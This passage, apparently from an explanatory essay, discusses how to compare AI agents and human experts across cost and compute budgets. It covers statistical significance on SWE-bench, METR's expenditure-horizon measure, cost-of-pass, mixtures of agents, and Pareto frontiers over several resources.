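On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software repair tasks, the most accurate run cost $170.78, and another cost $34.16. The cheaper run was 14.6 percentage points less accurate, but that is only seven fewer successes on 48 tasks. The statistical test uses only tasks where one run succeeded and the other failed. At least six such tasks, all favouring the same run, are needed to make luck an unlikely explanation, and more are needed when comparing 561 pairs of runs. Failing to separate two runs doesn't show that they are equally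 good. On USACO, a set of 307 programming problems, all four steps along the curve were statistically clear.

Costs need checking too. The published cost of one run was $489.29, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76 from its token records. The difference came from two ways of counting stored prompts. On a logarithmic cost axis, that error moves the point by 3.5 doublings.

A buyer who needs only one good agent can avoid most of the cost of running everything at every budget. In simulations on the SWE-bench records, Srinivasan and Menzies spent equal amounts on all the candidates, dropped the less accurate half, and repeated. For 6.6% of the cost of running everything, this usually found an affordable agent that couldn't be distinguished in the data from the best affordable one. The saving is smaller if task costs aren't known in advance.

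The measurer can then remove dominated systems from the plot, if the systems that beat them do so by more than the noise. The report should also state which budgets nobody tested. Someone who tested A and B only up to 2^20 trials would see A ahead throughout, but its lead would shrink from 10 bits to 5 over the last ten doublings. The lines would meet at 2^30 trials if they stayed straight, but that is an extrapolation.

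### Where people and agents cross

RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, was an early case of crossing curves. Agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 professionals, who were asked to get a good score within two hours and the best score they could by the eighth. For the human scores at 16 and 32 hours, METR took the best of two and four eight-hour attempts by different people, respectively.

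The long end of the human curve therefore reflects brute force by multiple people. METR warns that this part of the curve may not represent what one person could do in 16 hours, and that asking people for good scores at both two and eight hours may have lowered both scores.

METR built the curves of the language model DeepSeek-R1 in a similar way, from the best of many half-hour runs. With 16 hours per task, or 32 runs, R1 matched roughly the 28th percentile of the human experts and did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in one hour. So o1 had a resource multiplier of about 16 relative to R1, or four doublings.

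Later models passed these tasks much more often. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses logs that METR released, gives pass rates of 7% for o1, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each result is only a pass or a fail, so we can't tell from these figures whether the newer models' curves still cross the human curve, or at what budget.

METR (2026) later proposed the crossing point as a measure. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time. It interviewed two leading contributors, had a language model estimate the work behind each record, and concluded that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement.

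METR then let six models spend up to $10,000 each on improving a record from March 2026. Two of them found nothing that survived retesting, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
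| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

GPT-5.5 ranks above Opus 4.8 at the lowest human cost and below it at the other two, although the agents' own curves are the same in every row. These models are no longer the newest. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 performs similarly with 26% fewer computing steps, which would shift its curve to the left.

A crossing point exists only if one curve flattens sooner than the other. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents' curves flatten sooner, because agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Spending on agents solves many problems cheaply, but after that, further spending solves almost no more.

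As a result, the average return on agents overstates the return on the next dollar spent on them. A firm that maximizes value net of cost keeps spending until another dollar returns one dollar of value. Cunningham shows that, at that point, spending divided by value equals the elasticity of the curve. With an elasticity of 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, the firm gets $10 of value per dollar spent on agents and $2 per dollar spent on people. It has no reason to move money from people to agents, because the last dollar spent on each returns the same amount.

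An agent that beats people at every budget has no expenditure horizon. This was the case on the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against total cost, because Opus 5.5 consistently scored higher than the experts for less money.

### Dollars, seconds and mixtures

François Chollet also co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles that are new to them and plots their scores against cost per task. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the foundation's first set of puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. A plain leaderboard would list only the higher score, while a reader of the plot can see that the last 12 points took more than seven doublings of computation.

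When a measure counts two resources, each can have its own frontier. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that different agents define the frontiers for speed and cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning effort matched the highest score, held by GPT-6 Astra, in almost the same time, but for $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. Using more resources doesn't always raise the score. In one comparison, low and medium reasoning effort both scored 91.6%, but medium took 250 seconds per task instead of 127 and cost about twice as much, so the low setting dominates it.

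A run on the frontier can also be a poor choice because a mixture of two other agents does better. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a user can mix two agents by choosing between them at random for each task. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and another solves 80% at $5. Sending half the tasks to each solves 60% at an average of $3. A third agent that solves 55% at $3 is on the frontier, because neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate, but the mixture solves more tasks at the same average cost. Mixing helps a user whose budget limits the average cost, but not one who can never spend more than $3 on a task. On a plot, the mixtures form a straight line only if the cost axis is linear.

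### Getting one number back from a curve

Cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success, is one such number. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the economics of production, where firms compare the lowest cost of making one unit of output, and treats a correct answer as the unit. A model that never solves a problem has an infinite cost-of-pass, so the paper adds a human expert as a fallback. It takes the cheaper of the model and the expert for each problem, then averages over the problems.

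| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000048 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| OpenAI o1 | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

The small Llama model does addition at about 1/400 of o1's cost. On the harder tests, most of the cost reported for the Llama model is the expert's pay.

Cost-of-pass reconstructs a curve from one budget by assuming that the user repeats independent attempts until one works. It therefore misses anything a single long run can do that several short ones can't. It also ignores limits on spending. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs $0.10 and succeeds 9.5% of the time. The cheaper model has the lower cost-of-pass, $1.05 against $1.11. But a user with $1 to spend succeeds 90% of the time with one attempt with the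 expensive model and 63% of the time with ten attempts with the cheaper one.

Other scalars require the measurer to choose something too. For A and B, every choice below can go either way:

| Scalar | Choice that puts A first | Choice that puts B first |
|---|---|---|
| Result at one budget | 2^20 trials: 30 bits against 25 | 2^40 trials: 40 against 45 |
| Average over budgets, one per doubling | 2^10 to 2^40: 32.5 bits against 30 | 2^10 to 2^60: 37.5 against 40 |
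| Trials needed for a set result | 30 bits: 2^20 against 2^25 | 40 bits: 2^40 against 2^35 |
| Result minus cost, at each system's best budget | One bit is worth a million trials: 29.0 against 24.0 | One bit is worth a trillion trials: 39.0 against 43.9 |

Averaging requires knowing how often each budget will come up. Measuring the resources needed to reach a set result requires choosing a target, and the measure is infinite for a system that never reaches it. The last row follows a suggestion in METR's review of capability measures. The buyer states what a better result is worth, and each system uses the budget that maximizes the value of its result minus the resources spent. A and B tie when one more bit is worth about a billion trials.

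Averages also mislead when the weights differ between systems. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) measures how much money AI agents waste on payments and on research. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% on payments and 39.2% on research, while Claude Opus 5.5 wasted 3.6% and 48.8%. Fable wasted less in both categories but more of its total spending, 24.4% compared with 20.2% for Opus. Judging from these figures, this happened because research made up about 59% of Fable's spending and only 37% of Opus's. Any average over tasks or budgets should therefore use the same weights for every system.

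Another scalar is the area that a system or a group of systems dominates on the plot, out to some reference point. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), which looks for good ways to assign language models to the steps of a workflow, puts the reference point at zero quality and 1.05 times the highest cost in the comparison. With this choice, the cost of a third system can change the order of two others. Suppose one system scores 40% for $1 and another scores 80% for $50. If the most expensive system in the comparison costs $100, their areas are 0.396 and 0.419, so the second ranks higher. If the most expensive system costs $60, the areas are 0.394 and 0.165, so the first ranks higher.

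### When almost nothing is ranked

Frontiers work well with one resource, and in the leaderboard data they eliminated 84% of the runs. They eliminate far fewer systems as resources are added. If results and resources were unrelated, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other would be 1/2 with one resource, 1/4 with two and 1/16 with four. Among 20 such systems, an average of 3.6 would be on the frontier with one resource, 7.3 with two and 14.2 with four. A report that counted time, energy, memory and data separately could leave most of its systems unranked.

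In real systems, better results usually take more resources, so even more systems are on the frontier than in this model. But time, energy and money tend to rise together, so four resources may separate systems no more than two would.

A list of 14 unbeaten systems doesn't settle which one a buyer should choose, or which of two designs a laboratory should develop. The hard part is judging what each resource is worth, which a plot doesn't show. Anyone who picks a system has made that judgement, and a measurer who publishes a single score has made it for the readers. If the measurer declares the weights, readers can check them and substitute their own. By Jiang's result on exponents, a dominated system stays behind the one that dominates it under every positive weighting.

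Fixed weights can miss some options on the frontier, though. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, *Which Model for Which Role?* found 15 assignments on the frontier, but only 6 of them could come first under any fixed price for quality. A buyer can still find the other nine by choosing the best result under a spending cap.

A benchmark can declare a range of weights instead of a single set. *Agent Money Benchmark* reports which agent wastes least at each mix of spending. Fable 5.2 leads when payments make up less than 83% of the total, GPT-6.1 Sol leads from 83% to 97%, and GPT-6 Astra leads above that. A company that knows its own mix can look up which agent wastes least, but the boundaries are estimates. At an even mix, Fable wastes $21.0 of every $100 and GPT-6.1 Sol wastes $24.6, but their 95% intervals overlap ($12.5 to $29.4 and $9.4 to $35.9).
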